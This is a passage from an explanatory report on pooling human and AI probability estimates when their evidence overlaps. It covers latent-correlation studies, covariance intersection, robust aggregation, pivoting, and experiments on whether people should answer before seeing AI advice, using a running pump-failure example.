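*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimates dependence from labelled examples. People and image-recognition networks separately classified noisy pictures of objects such as chairs, boats and cats. The networks gave a probability for every label, but people gave only their best answer and a confidence of low, medium or high. To make these comparable, the paper assumes that every person and network has a hidden score for each label, which is higher on average for the correct one. It then estimates how strongly two classifiers' hidden scores are correlated, given the correct label.

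This latent correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. The estimates involving people were less certain, because a person's single confidence rating contains less information than a network's full set of probabilities. Each participant had classified few images, so the researchers used the same parameters for everyone, and the figure of 0.4 therefore describes a typical person. Some of the networks, including AlexNet, are now many years old, and people's correlation with current models could be quite different.

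The method estimates how private judgments depend on each other on one kind of task. It doesn't measure uptake, because the participants didn't see the networks' answers. Its estimates also depend on the form assumed for the hidden scores. Trick and Rothkopf fitted their own correlation model in two steps, first modeling each classifier alone and then estimating the correlation. They did this because it was more robust on real data than estimating everything at once.

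In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) replaced the hidden scores with an ordinary logistic regression, which learns from past outcomes how much weight to give each source. They tested it on the same images and on a task in which neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models had to tell real research abstracts from altered ones. The regression doesn't estimate a correlation, but it was more accurate than Steyvers and colleagues' model on both tasks.

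For the pump, such a regression would predict failure from the operator's reported log-odds and the AI's. If her uptake is constant and the example's other assumptions hold, a long enough record gives her report a weight of 1 and the AI's a weight of 1 − β, which is exactly the correction derived earlier. If she also had a share λ of the AI's evidence before reading the screen, the AI's weight is 1 − λ − β. The regression estimates the sum λ + β but not λ and β separately. The plant can therefore get a good pooled credence under its present arrangements without knowing whether agreement comes from reading the screen or from shared knowledge. It needs to know this when it changes the screen, the model or the operators' instructions, because λ and β may then change by different amounts.

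Yáñez and colleagues also found that question difficulty correlated more strongly between language models than between models and people. This suggests that a person adds more to a model than a second model would, and human–model pairs were more accurate than pairs of models. But the correlations exaggerate the difference if the human measure is noisier, because noise lowers a correlation even if the underlying difficulties are the same. For people, difficulty was the share of correct answers, with only about five answers per question, while the models gave a continuous score on every question.

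### Asking people how dependent they are

When there are few past cases, the plant can ask its engineers for a judgment. Most people have little feeling for a correlation coefficient, but they may be able to answer a more concrete question: "If the AI's error is higher on one pump than on another, how likely is it that the operator's error is higher on that pump too?" For normally distributed errors, an answer c corresponds to

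ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

An answer of one half means no correlation, and two thirds means a correlation of 0.5. Answers of 0.60 and 0.75 correspond to correlations of 0.31 and 0.71, which span almost the whole range that was still plausible after 50 cases. The answer could replace data only if the engineer were unusually sure of it.

Such judgments are most useful just after a change, when few outcomes are available. An engineer may know that the new model receives vibration data that no operator can read, or that it learned from the plant's own manuals. Suppose the engineers put ρ at 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, and the estimate from later outcomes is 0.5. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives 0.35 after five cases and 0.46 after fifty, so the engineers' judgment has less influence as outcomes accumulate.

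The urn and adviser experiments described earlier give only mixed support for relying on people's judgment of shared evidence. An operator may also not know whether a figure she remembers came from a manual, a colleague or last month's AI report.

### What a log leaves out

If the software logged what it displayed, researchers can separate the archived answers an operator gave before opening the AI's estimate from those given afterwards. Ordinary work records often lack the information needed to do this. Wang used public data to reconstruct the history of three changes to Flask, an open-source web framework. The records contained 56 events, including eight reviews, but didn't show which messages the reviewers had read or whether AI was involved.

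A log also cannot replace a randomised experiment, because operators choose when to look at the screen. If they look mainly when a pump is difficult to judge, their answers after looking may be less accurate than their other answers, even if the AI helped them. The difference between the two sets of answers then reflects both the AI's influence and the difficulty of the pumps.

Records of sources show more than records of exposure, but interpreting them still requires a model. As Bara points out, a list of the documents behind each report doesn't show how strongly the shared documents make the reports depend on one another. The memo experiment described earlier is an example.

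A log of documents and messages can't capture evidence stored in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses in every answer. Information from many training texts changes these numbers together. When the model later estimates the risk for a pump, it doesn't reopen a manual or send a query that software could record. Bara writes a report as a function of the earlier reports, the parameters and random variation. The new report is certain to add nothing only if the parameters and random variation contain no information about the question beyond that in the earlier reports.

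Suppose the operator gives the AI her notes on the bearings, which justify odds of 2 to 1, and asks it to restate them as a probability. The AI has learned from its training text that this type of pump often fails, so it returns 75%, or 3 to 1. Her notes are the only source recorded in the log, so software that followed the log would discard the AI's answer as a copy and lose the additional evidence. The log would be the same if the operator already knew that this type of pump often fails but had left that out of her notes, in which case the AI would have added evidence that the two of them share.

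Testing a model without documents can show whether its parameters contribute any information. Bara asked his model to estimate each company's revenue from its name alone. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.165 with the true figures, and their typical error was about five times what always guessing the average would give. Poor estimates were to be expected because the companies were invented. A plant could ask its AI about real pumps by type and age alone, without the sensor record. Estimates that beat the base rate would show that the model gained relevant information from training. To learn whether the operator has the same information, the plant would have to ask her the same questions before she saw the AI's answers.

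## Which rule is safest when the overlap is unknown?

A plant that has just installed a new AI model has no record from which to estimate how much its operators' probabilities depend on the model's, and it may need a pooled probability today. It can use a pooling rule that limits the error from double counting at any degree of dependence, or it can ask its operators for more information than a single probability.

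### Averaging the precisions

Engineers who merge sensor readings often use covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997. The usual method for independent estimates adds their precisions (one divided by the variance). *State Estimation* (2026) gives the simplest case in which this goes wrong. Merging an estimate with its own copy halves the stated variance, although the copy adds nothing. Covariance intersection instead takes an average of the precisions, with weights that sum to one:

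combined precision = ω × AI's precision + (1 − ω) × operator's precision

Each source's weight in the combined estimate is its share of the combined precision. Two copies of the same estimate have the same precision, so averaging their precisions leaves the variance unchanged.

The table uses the earlier example, in which the AI estimates 10 weeks with an error variance of 1 and the operator estimates 11.5 weeks with an error variance of 4.

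| Weight ω on the AI | Combined estimate (weeks) | Stated variance | Actual variance, ρ = 0 | Actual variance, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.75 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 10.30 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 0.8 | 10.09 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The stated variance is never smaller than the actual one. Call the stated variance P. The actual variance is largest when the errors are perfectly correlated, and it is then

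P² × (ω/σ_A + (1 − ω)/σ_H)²

The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so this is at most P² × (ω/σ_A² + (1 − ω)/σ_H²). The last bracket is the combined precision, 1/P, so the actual variance is at most P. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* calls an estimator with this property conservative. The proof assumes that neither source understates its variance. If an operator states too small a variance because she has counted some evidence twice, covariance intersection carries her overconfidence into the combined estimate.

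Users normally choose the ω that minimizes the stated uncertainty. For a single quantity, a weighted average of two precisions is largest when all the weight is on the larger one, so the best setting here is ω = 1, which keeps the AI's estimate and drops the operator's.

Covariance intersection is more useful when there are several quantities to estimate. Suppose the plant needs the total hours of repair work on a pump's bearings and seals. The operator's error variance is 1 for the bearings and 4 for the seals, the AI's is 4 for the bearings and 1 for the seals, and each source's two errors are uncorrelated. Either source alone gives a total with a variance of 5. Using the operator's figure for the bearings and the AI's for the seals gives a variance of up to 4, because those two errors might be correlated. Covariance intersection with equal weights guarantees a variance of at most 3.2.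 If the two sources' errors are in fact independent, the actual variance is 1.6, half the guaranteed maximum. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) describes this as accepting conservatism in exchange for consistency.

When sources are independent, covariance intersection overstates the variance, and the overstatement grows with the number of sources. For twenty independent and equally accurate operators, it gives the variance of a single operator, whatever the weights. With equal weights, the actual variance is a twentieth of that, so the resulting interval is about four and a half times too wide.

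Koliander and colleagues point out that for normal distributions covariance intersection is a form of logarithmic pooling. Raising two normal curves to the powers ω and 1 − ω and multiplying them averages their precisions. Doing the same with probabilities for a yes-or-no question averages their log-odds. Like covariance intersection, the logarithmic pool is too cautious when the evidence is independent, giving 0.739 for the pump where 0.889 is justified. But covariance intersection's guarantee concerns variances and doesn't carry over to probabilities. In the earlier example with vibration and temperature, both sources gave 60% when the correct figure was 40%, and their logarithmic average is also 60%.

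### Planning for the worst dependence

Robust aggregation is a more general approach. The designer lists the dependence structures that seem possible, works out how badly each rule could do under any of them, and picks the rule whose worst result is least bad. This is like a game against an adversary who chooses the structure. In a proof in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017), the adversary mixes several structures that can produce the same forecasts, so the person combining the forecasts can't tell which structure produced them.

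*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021; revised September 2026) solves the problem for decision makers who know how each source's signals relate to the truth but nothing about how the sources relate to each other. If there are two possible states and two possible actions, decision makers get the best guarantee by following the best single source and ignoring the rest.

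In the paper's example, a health agency must decide whom to treat for Covid. Half of the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treatment gains 30 units for a Covid patient and loses 20 for a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. A cough therefore points to Covid, and so does the absence of a fever. No study has looked at both symptoms together. Treating everyone with a cough yields

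½ × (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5

per patient, and treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5. Both figures hold at any correlation between the symptoms.

The safest rule is to treat exactly the patients who cough, which yields 8.5 however the two symptoms are related. No rule can guarantee more. Suppose Covid patients without a fever always have a cough, and flu patients without a fever never do. Even a doctor who knew this would treat exactly the patients who cough. If the symptoms are instead conditionally independent, the best rule is to treat anyone who has a cough or no fever, which yields 8.75, but that rule yields only 7.5 in the first case. By using cough alone, the agency gives up 0.25 units if the symptoms are conditionally independent and avoids losing 1.0 in the bad case.

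With more actions, several sources can be useful. If the agency also has a flu treatment with mirror-image payoffs, it can use the cough to decide on one treatment and the fever to decide on the other. This guarantees 17 units, compared with 15 from either symptom alone. De Oliveira and colleagues show that, with two states, a decision maker needs at most one fewer source than there are actions. A plant choosing only between replacing a pump and leaving it could therefore ignore nineteen of its twenty operators. Lin and Chen call such results degenerate and note that worst-case analysis often leads to them.

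### Knowing only a limit on the dependence

Few plants are quite so ignorant. The manager may know that the operator and the AI share some evidence, yet doubt that either is a copy of the other. Levy and Razin, in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, model someone who understands each source by itself and sets a limit, a, on how far the sources can depart from independence. For every outcome and every combination of reports, the limit requires

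1/a ≤ P(outcome and both reports) / [P(outcome) × P(operator's report | outcome) × P(AI's report | outcome)] ≤ a

At a = 1, the sources must be conditionally independent. A larger a allows more dependence.

For the pump, multiplying the odds gives 8 to 1. The two probabilities in the likelihood ratio can each be wrong by up to a factor of a, in opposite directions, so the correct odds lie between 8/a² and 8a².

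| Limit a | Lowest odds | Highest odds | Range of credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 |
| 1.41 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 0.800 to 0.941 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 32 to 1 | 0.667 to 0.970 |

The range in the second row is just wide enough to include the correct odds in the manual example, 4 to 1. In general, Levy and Razin prove that the limit a and the naive credence, which assumes independence, determine the whole set of credences to consider. A manager who dislikes ambiguity then judges each action by the credence that makes it look worst. If replacement is worthwhile only at odds above 6 to 1, he leaves the pump running whenever a exceeds about 1.15.

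This caution can disappear when there are many sources. Suppose twenty operators each report evidence of 2 to 1 for failure. The naive odds are about a million to 1, and a limit of a = 2 lowers them only to 262,144 to 1. Levy and Razin show that as the naive credence becomes very precise, the whole set shrinks towards it, so a manager who considers many correlation scenarios acts like one who considers none. They apply this result to securities backed by large pools of mortgages. They also cite Nate Silver's remark that his model would have given Hillary Clinton a 99.8% chance of winning the 2016 American election if it had assumed that polling errors in different states were independent.

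Holding a fixed as the number of sources grows is a strong assumption, though, because a manager who adds operators without raising the limit unknowingly rules out copying. In the first alarm example, both alarms went off for 4% of sound pumps if they were independent and 20% if one copied the other, so a must be at least 5 to allow for copying. For twenty copies of the alarm, a must be at least 5¹⁹, or about 19 trillion.

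### Why calibration is not enough

These precautions are needed even when the sources are well calibrated, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their theorem covers rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer without using chance or past data on how the sources' answers and the outcomes occur together. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is always at least as accurate as the *least* accurate source. They prove that every reliable rule essentially follows the same source every time. The only real exception is that it may defer to another source that reports exactly 0% or 100%.

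A small example, built with the method of the paper's proof, shows how averaging can go wrong. A plant has 34 pumps, and the rule predicts failure whenever the average credence is above 50%.

| Number of pumps | True state | Operator | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sound | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | Failing | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | Failing | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | Sound | 80% | 40% | 60% |
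| 2 | Failing | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 12 | Failing | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The operator and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The operator gives 40% to five pumps, of which two fail, and 80% to fifteen, of which twelve fail. She makes five mistakes on her own, and so does the AI. The average makes six because it predicts that every pump will fail, and six are sound. The equal-weight logarithmic and multiplicative pools make the same six mistakes, since they are always on the same side of 50% as the average.

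Calibration describes how often a source is right across all the cases where it gives a certain figure, so a calibrated source can still be unreliable in the cases where the other source disagrees. Here the AI's 80% is right for twelve pumps out of fifteen, but for none of the three that the operator puts at 40%. Peng and colleagues warn against deferring to a source merely because it is very confident, since even a calibrated 95% can be far off when the other source disagrees.

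The theorem rules out a guarantee, but averaging may still beat both sources on most real tasks. The theorem also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the plant instead scores probabilities by squared error, a plain average is never worse than the worse source. Nor does the theorem exclude rules that rely on known independence or on a record of how the sources behave together. Without either, a plant that insists on reliability has to pick one source, and calibration alone doesn't show which is better. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin's agency, by contrast, knew that the cough was the better guide.

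### Asking people to predict one another

The other approach is to collect information that shows what people have in common. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the wisdom of crowds when information is shared*, use two numbers from each person, an estimate and a prediction of the average estimate that others will give. Their method, called pivoting, moves the average estimate away from the average prediction:

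pivoted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

Suppose a large group of operators estimate how many weeks the pump has left. They have all read the AI's estimate of 10 weeks, and each has made a private observation. The private observations average 14 weeks, which is the true figure. If each operator gives equal weight to the AI's estimate and her own observation, the average of their estimates is 12 weeks.

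An operator who predicts the others' answers knows they have read the AI's estimate of 10 weeks. She doesn't know their private observations, and her best guess at them is her own estimate. An operator at 13 weeks therefore predicts an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × 13 = 11.5, and one at 11 weeks predicts 10.5. The average prediction is 11, which is closer to the AI's estimate than the operators' average estimate of 12, because everyone knows about the shared evidence but each knows only her own part of the private evidence. The pivoted estimate is 12 + (12 − 11) = 13.

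Pivoting has reduced the weight on the AI's estimate from a half to a quarter. To reach 14, one would divide the one-week gap by the weight that operators give their private observations, which is one half here. In this model, one can infer that weight from the answers, because two operators whose estimates differ by two weeks give predictions that differ by one week.

If the operators had no shared evidence, each would expect the others to agree with her on average. The gap would be zero, so pivoting would leave the average unchanged. Unlike covariance intersection, it therefore doesn't penalise independent groups. But it relies on people to judge what others know. If operators assumed that everybody thinks as they do, they would predict 12 and there would be no correction. If they underrated their colleagues' observations and predicted 9, the pivoted estimate would be 15, which is too high.

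The correction also magnifies chance errors in the private observations, since it raises their weight from a half to three quarters. These errors average out across a large group, but not with a single operator. Where the shared evidence is the AI's own estimate, the software already has it and may be able to subtract it directly. Pivoting seems more useful for evidence that isn't logged, such as an old manual or a rumour about a bad batch of seals.

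### Asking for reasons

A person's reasons can show which evidence she shares with the AI. If the operator says that the bearings are noisy, her evidence is new, but if she cites the same manual passage as the AI, that passage should count only once.

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) model this formally in *Tell Me Why*. They treat each expert's information as a collection of small pieces, some of which other experts also have. The pieces are independent once the truth is fixed. An expert who gives only a probability reveals the sum of their pieces, but one who gives reasons reveals the pieces themselves. When experts give reasons in turn, each can skip the pieces already mentioned and add only new ones.

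Writing reasons takes effort, so Srinivasan and colleagues also design a payment scheme. A supervisor reads the reports and updates a public credence after each one. The supervisor's reward depends on the accuracy of that credence, and each expert's reward depends on how much their report improved it. Accuracy is measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Suppose the operator's explanation moves the supervisor from 0.800 to 0.889. The operator gains 0.105 if the pump fails and loses 0.588 if it doesn't, so her expected gain is 0.028 if 0.889 is the correct credence. If her explanation only repeats the manual, the supervisor's credence doesn't change and she earns nothing.

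Under this scheme, an expert could skip the work of explaining and still earn the same reward if the supervisor would respond to a bare number as they would to a number with a reason. The supervisor must therefore commit in advance to ignoring any report without a reason. Honest credences and honest reasons then form an equilibrium, meaning no expert can expect to gain by doing something else while the others keep to it.

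This is a mathematical result about ideal reasoners, and the reasons that people and models actually give are less complete. An engineer may have forgotten where she learned a fact, and a language model's explanation may leave out what the model learned in training. Reasons and logs can show that two people relied on the same pressure gauge, but not that the gauge reads high.

### What each method needs and what it can lose

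| Method | What it needs | Cost if the sources are independent | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance intersection for one quantity | An honest variance from each source | Drops the less precise source | A source understates its variance |
| Best single source | How each source's signals relate to the truth | Loses whatever the others would add | The chosen source gets worse, and nothing checks it |
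| Limit on dependence | The naive credence and a limit a | Passes up actions that the evidence supports | The true dependence exceeds the limit |
| Pivoting | Estimates and predictions from a sizeable group | Little, apart from extra noise | People misjudge what others know |
| Asking for reasons | Full and honest explanations | The time it takes to write and read them | People misstate their evidence or can't put it into words |

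The first three methods require nothing new from the operators, so software can apply them immediately if it has the inputs in the second column. The last two take time but can recover evidence that the others discard. Collecting judgments before people see the AI's estimate is another way to gain information and can be combined with any method in the table.

### When caution loses a correct warning

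Rules that guard against the worst case can perform poorly in ordinary cases. Suppose again that replacing a failing pump gains 1 unit and replacing a sound one loses 6. Half of all pumps are failing. The AI's alarm goes off for 80% of failing pumps and 20% of sound ones, and the operator hears a noise in 60% of failing pumps and 30% of sound ones. Neither warning justifies a replacement by itself, so the best-source rule never replaces a pump and gains nothing.

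Replacing a pump when both warnings occur gains an average of 0.06 units per pump if the sources are conditionally independent. In the worst case, where every false alarm from the AI coincides with a noise, it loses an average of 0.40 units. A manager following the worst-case rule would therefore not replace the pump, even if the worst case had only a one in a million chance of being true. A manager who considered just these two possibilities and maximised expected value would replace it whenever the chance of the worst case was below 13%. This requires estimating the probability of the dependence, which robust methods are designed to avoid, but even a rough estimate may be better than acting as though the worst case were certain.

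Averaging can also dilute a warning from one person. Suppose the AI estimates a 10% chance of failure and twenty operators adopt that figure. One of them then finds a crack in the casing, evidence that favours failure by 81 to 1, and raises her estimate to 90%. The others haven't seen the crack, so 90% is also the correct pooled figure. The linear pool gives 14% and the equal-weight logarithmic pool 12%. If everyone predicts that the others will say 10%, pivoting gives 18%. An AI that acted on the logarithmic pool would leave the pump running unless a failure cost more than about eight times as much as a replacement.

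Asking for reasons is the most likely of the methods in the table to save this warning, because the supervisor can tell from the word "crack" that one operator has evidence nobody else has used. But the payment scheme protects only warnings that people can explain. If an experienced operator thought the pump sounded wrong but couldn't say why, the supervisor would have promised to ignore her.

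## Should people answer before they see the AI's estimate?

The plant can ask for the operator's credence and lock it before showing her the AI's estimate. She then can't build that estimate into her answer, so her uptake β is zero for that case and the plant doesn't have to estimate β. In the running example, multiplying her odds by the AI's then gives the correct 8 to 1. If she changes her mind after seeing the AI's estimate, the pool still uses her first answer.

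Having people answer first also shows when they have nothing to add. If an operator says "I don't know", the pool should stay at the AI's estimate. If she sees that estimate first, she may repeat the AI's 80% instead, and the software will count it twice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that this happens often. In one of its experiments, people withheld judgment about 30 percentage points less often when they had AI advice, and they were also less accurate.

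### Three ways to order the work

| Workflow | What the operator sees before her first answer | Who makes the final estimate | What the record shows about uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, then decision | The pump and the AI's estimate | The operator | Nothing |
| Answer, then revision | The pump only | The operator, after seeing the AI's estimate | How far she moved |
| Separate answers, combined by rule | The pump only | The software | Uptake is zero |

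Most experiments compare the first two workflows, and their results conflict. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, and the others gave a provisional diagnosis first. Those who answered first rarely revised their diagnosis and agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, even though it was more accurate than the radiologists. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, suggests that experts resist advice that arrives after their judgment because any contradiction is then obvious, and senior experts may feel that it threatens their standing.

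*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for physicians who thought aloud while diagnosing. They were most accurate when the AI's advice came after their initial diagnosis and least accurate without advice. Those who answered first were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and gained more from good advice that contradicted them.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 70 American doctors worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85% overall, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who had the AI from the start scored about 9 points higher.

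Answering before seeing the AI's estimate therefore has no consistent effect on how well people use advice. The argument for collecting first answers is that they give the software an estimate that the AI's output on the case hasn't influenced. This argument holds even if people's final decisions are no better.

The AI should also make its estimate before it sees the person's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that they influenced its analysis anyway. The plant's software should therefore store the AI's estimate before passing the AI anything the operator wrote.

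### The hybrid confirmation tree

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the third workflow for yes-or-no decisions. In their rule, the hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen either answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated the tree using ten existing datasets in which people had judged cases both with and without AI advice. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The datasets contained 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. For each case, the researchers formed every ordered pair of people who had judged it without advice, inserted the AI's answer between them, and counted how often the tree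 ended on the correct answer. They compared this with how often people were correct after seeing the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27, although the intervals for four individual datasets included zero. In three datasets, the advised people had first recorded an answer and then revised it. The tree was still 4.6 to 5.8 points more accurate there, so answering first and then revising didn't produce the same gain.

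The tree takes up a second person's time whenever it needs a tiebreaker, which happened in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for hotel reviews. A supplementary table gives a slightly lower minimum, 20%, for colonoscopy experts. The choice of tiebreaker also matters. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without advice, the tree was 6 to 17 points ahead of advice with tiebreakers from the most accurate third, but 1 to 3 points behind with tiebreakers from the least accurate third.

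### Where the gain comes from

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13% (figures are rounded).

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Advised person ends on the correct answer | Tiebreaker gives the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
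| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People given the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, which helped them only when the AI was wrong. The tree gains 0.21 × (71 − 34) = 7.8 points in the first row and loses 0.13 × (80 − 47) = 4.3 points in the second. The net gain of 3.5 points is somewhat below the 4.45 points that Berger and colleagues estimated with a statistical model.

By the same figures, the tiebreakers and the AI were each right in about 62% of the disagreements, so always following the AI would have done about as well, on average, as the tree. In an earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the tree beat a majority vote of three people in six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. The tree's advantage over advice seems to come largely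 from giving an accurate AI more influence while still having a person approve every decision, as law or ethics may require.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of independence, because the tree can use two people while the advised workflow uses one. A fairer test would give the advised person a colleague to consult in disputed cases. A real tiebreaker would also know that the AI and a colleague had disagreed, but the people in the datasets didn't.

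Recorded first answers can show why people who get AI advice do worse than they could. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare these people with an ideal decision maker who sees the case and both answers and picks the one more likely to be right. They divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. The ten datasets show signs of both. People followed the AI in about 29% of disagreements, although it was right in 62%, and they accepted correct advice only 14 percentage points more often than incorrect advice.

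Berger and colleagues derive how well people would have to sort good advice from bad for advice to win. Let p_H and p_AI be the accuracy of each person and of the AI. After a disagreement, an advised person accepts a share f of correct advice and a share g of incorrect advice. If all errors are independent,

accuracy of the tree = p_H·p_AI + p_H·(1 − p_AI)·p_H + (1 − p_H)·p_AI·p_H

accuracy with advice = p_H·p_AI + p_H·(1 − p_AI)·(1 − g) + (1 − p_H)·p_AI·f

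If people and the AI are equally accurate, with p_H = p_AI = p, advice works better when f − g > 2p − 1. At 80% accuracy, people's acceptance rate would have to be over 60 percentage points higher for correct advice than for incorrect advice. At 55%, the gap only has to exceed 10 points, because the tiebreaker is little better than a coin toss.

### Errors shared without contact

When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, tiebreakers were right in only 47% of cases, so more than half the time they made the AI's mistake without having seen its answer. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, tiebreakers would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, but when the AI was right, they were right 71% of the time. The gap is more striking because the first person had judged correctly in the cases the AI got wrong, which should be a sign that those cases were not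 especially hard for people.

Here β was zero, so the shared errors can't come from people reading the AI's answer. Some cases, such as a malignant mole that looks harmless, probably mislead both people and the AI. People and the AI may also have learned the same misleading rule. In one dataset, on news headlines, the researchers counted the AI's "unsure" as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the pattern there. But the same tendencies appeared in all ten datasets.

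The tree cannot correct an error that the first person shares with the AI, because their agreement ends the process. The rounded figures imply that both were wrong in about 10% of all cases, compared with 7% if their errors had been independent. Greater correlation also reduces the tree's potential benefit. In simulations for *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the tree never beat both the AI alone and a human majority when people's decisions correlated strongly with one another's and with the AI's, however accurate the people and the AI were.

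Overall, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people when the AI was wrong, and 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate than advised people whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right 77% of the time on average, but a plant should also consider what each kind of error costs. The tree correctly identified more positive cases than advised people in all ten datasets, but more negative cases in only half of them. If a positive case is a failing pump and replacing a sound one is very expensive, a plant could lose money by using the tree even if it is more accurate overall.

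Pooling credences has the same weakness. Software that multiplies the odds an operator gave before seeing the AI's estimate by the AI's odds avoids the double counting that comes from reading the estimate first, but it still assumes that the two estimates are conditionally independent.

### Does a fixed rule waste what people could learn?

One objection to separate answers is that a person can learn something from the AI's output that no fixed rule can use. In the earlier example with vibration and temperature, an operator who knew that both readings were high could have worked out that the pump was probably running at full load, but a rule that received only the two probabilities could not. *It Depends on the Timing* reports a similar benefit for teams that designed a new product with help from a chatbot. Teams made better decisions when the chatbot gave them critical information in the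 first half of their discussion than when it did so in the second half.

However, some apparent learning is only a change of weights. Wang considers a rule that gives a person's estimate and the AI's equal weight. Suppose the person's error variance is 4, the AI's is 1, and their errors are independent. The average then has a variance of 1.25. If the person first moves 60% of the way towards the AI's estimate, the variance of the average falls to 0.80. A rule could achieve exactly the same result without showing the person the AI's estimate, by putting a weight of 0.2 on the person's original estimate and 0.8 on the AI's. For advice to add something that a rule can't, it must change how the person interprets the evidence, as in the pump example.

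### Careless first answers

People may put little effort into a first answer if they know the AI's will follow. Two studies are mildly reassuring. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians who answered first did better, and attributes this partly to their reading the clinical information more thoroughly. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, answering first didn't lengthen the task. But participants in both studies could revise their answers, and neither study followed people for months while their first answers went straight into a formula.

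Careless first answers would also make AI assistance look better than it is. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the 75% figure for doctors without AI came from the first answers of doctors who were about to consult the AI. If they had saved effort for the second stage, part of the measured gain would have come from that extra effort rather than from the AI. A plant could discourage this by scoring operators on their first answers and by making the first answer final in a random share of cases, without telling them in advance which ones.

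### What a first answer can't remove

Hiding today's estimate doesn't remove what a person has learned from a year of reading the AI's earlier ones. In the trial, 42% of the doctors who answered first already used generative AI frequently, and only 9% had never used it. An operator who has seen hundreds of alarms may have learned which vibration patterns the AI flags as dangerous, and may now use those patterns in her own judgments. If half of the AI's evidence, in log-odds, is already in her first answer, multiplying her odds by the AI's gives 16 to 1 instead of the correct 8 to 1, even though β is zero for this pump.

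Text that the operator and the AI both learned from has the same effect, as in the manual example. In both cases, the remaining problem is the overlap λ. Having people answer before they see the AI's estimate makes λ easier to estimate because β is zero, but someone still has to estimate λ from past outcomes and update that estimate as habits change.

Answering first may slow the growth of λ by keeping people in practice. Berger and colleagues cite a concern that people who routinely receive advice will lose the skills they need to judge it, and argue that answering separately helps preserve those skills. Their study used existing data, so it could not test this.

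### Dividing the tasks

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose to separate people and AI by task. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises their editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They argue that radiologists neither trust AI enough to benefit from it nor distrust it enough to ignore it, and that clear roles would end this. They describe three arrangements:

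- The AI works first, for example by preparing the clinical background from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist works first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- A triage step allocates cases, so that the AI handles some alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and both work on the rest.

When only one party makes the estimate, software has nothing to pool and can't double count. But the estimate then draws on only one party's evidence. If the plant assigned the pump to the AI alone, it would act on odds of 4 to 1 and never learn about the bearings. Double counting can return if the AI prepares the background for a radiologist and software later combines her estimate with one that an AI derived from the same records. The editorial argues for pilot programmes but doesn't report a trial, so it can't show whether dividing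 the tasks is more accurate than combining separate answers.

### When advice is still the better design

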